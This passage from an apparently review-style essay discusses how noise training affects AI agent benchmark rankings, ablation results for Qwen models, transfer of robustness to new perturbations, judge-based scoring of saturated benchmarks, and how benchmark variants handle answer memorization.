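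This training had a larger effect on the ranking. LongCat came first of the eight models on τ²-Noise and second on Vita-Noise, but would have come fifth on both without noise training. When the leading models score so closely, the ranking may mostly reflect which models were trained on similar noise.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tested the idea on two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The model makes 64 attempts at each training task, at most half of them with noise. The program increases the noise once the success rates on clean and noisy attempts are within five points. It also compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, so the model isn't penalized for getting a harder version.

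The researchers then removed parts of the method. These are Qwen3-8B's scores on VitaBench's delivery tasks, averaged over four attempts:

| Training | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| No noise | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75% | 13.25% |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| Full method | 22.25% | 21.50% |

Training barely helped when every attempt included noise. With the full method, the noisy score came within a point of the clean one, so noise no longer added much difficulty for this model and domain. Noise still made the retail tasks harder, where Qwen3-8B's score dropped by 11 points after training with the full method, compared with 15 after training without noise. Across both models and six domains, noise training raised noisy scores by 1.3 to 7.0 points and clean scores by 0.5 to 3.0.

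These gains carry over to new tasks but not necessarily to new kinds of noise. They were tested on AgentNoiseBench, which has several of the same authors and mostly the same categories of noise. An agent that learned to repeat a search after a truncated result might still fail when a tool's parameters change.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools to answer questions about places and do calculations, either by imitating examples or through reinforcement learning. They then tested it on kinds of changes that they had kept out of the training data. Some were superficial, such as renaming the `arguments` field to `args`. Others altered the meaning, so that a tool that had always halved a number might now multiply it by 0.1, with the new rule in its description.

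Both kinds of training led to nearly perfect scores under familiar conditions, but both models got worse when conditions changed. The model trained by imitation depended too heavily on memorized names and sequences of calls. The model trained by reinforcement learning interpreted the tools' meaning better but had trouble recognizing tasks it should refuse. Static training alone therefore doesn't produce general robustness. Lv and colleagues propose adding unusual tool results and altered names to the training examples. Since these resemble some of the test changes, success on a different kind of change, such as a reversed order of tools, would be better evidence of transfer.

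In AgentRobustBench, training a small model without runtime errors still made it better at handling them, which is some evidence that robustness transfers between kinds of perturbation. Training on one generator may therefore make other tests easier too, but maintainers can probably extend a benchmark's useful life by keeping both the tasks and some kinds of perturbation private. If scores also rise on the private perturbations, the benchmark has become easier partly because models have become more robust.

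### Getting more from the old tests

Another view is that a saturated benchmark still contains plenty of information, which pass/fail scoring discards. Two agents that each solve 99% of tasks may differ in cost, in how they work, or in the quality of their answers.

Efficiency is worth reporting in its own right, but which model is more efficient can depend on whether we count tool calls or text. On clean retail tasks, Chen, Cai and colleagues' noise-trained model made 6.7 tool calls per task, compared with 7.4 for the same model trained without noise. But the noise-trained model wrote about twice as much text.

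Simple features of solved transcripts, such as length, are a weak guide to ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, using them to predict performance on harder tasks lowered the mean squared error from 1.37 to 0.86, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. A judge model that compared transcripts in pairs lowered it to 0.26, a statistically significant improvement.

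The judge's advantage was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. In cybersecurity, hiding the tool calls and their results roughly quadrupled the judge's error. This is encouraging for tool use, where transcripts contain many such steps, though the study didn't include customer-service benchmarks.

The method needs harder tasks to measure the earlier models' ability, so it can't fully replace those tasks. It also failed when models changed most and a reliable forecast would have been most useful. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025.

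Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried judging answers more finely in *SEAL*. Eight models' answers to each task enter a knockout tournament. A judge compares two answers at a time using a checklist, which another model makes more detailed in later rounds, when the remaining answers are closer in quality. This takes about 12 language model calls per task, while comparing every pair would take 28.

On BFCL, the tournament's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from comparing every pair, but both methods use a judge, so their agreement doesn't show that either one picks the better agent. Both also separated the models less than BFCL's own grader did. The spread of scores was 0.80 times the grader's for the tournament and 0.64 times for comparing every pair. On school arithmetic, the tournament increased the spread tenfold. A plausible reason for the difference is that written solutions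 can vary in clarity, while two correct function calls are often almost identical.

### Do variants remove contamination?

Most harder variants don't rule out memorization, because they keep the original correct answer. If the dentist task leaked into a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answer, `e17` and `11/12/2026 10:00`. Rewording the request, adding fifty messages or hiding the date format leaves that answer correct, so the model may still pass from memory. If it fails after a light rewording, it may have relied on memory, or it may just be fragile.

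Changing the answer works better. If the user now wants Tuesday 15 December, a memorized date fails. The model could still have memorized which tools to call and in what order, so the change removes only part of the advantage of memorization. TASTE goes further by changing the customers, orders and sequences of calls, but it keeps τ²-Bench's tools and policies. The new tasks are also public, so they can leak like the old ones. The final writing and checking stage costs only about $2.50 per task, though, so replacing them regularly would be cheap.

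Guo, Xie and colleagues give contamination as one reason to keep updating benchmarks, but their experiment measures difficulty rather than contamination. A better test would compare the public seeds with new ones of matching difficulty, perturbing both sets in the same way. If a model has a higher clean score on the public seeds and also loses more on them when the answers change, it has probably memorized them. If its clean scores and drops are similar on both sets, it is more likely to be fragile.
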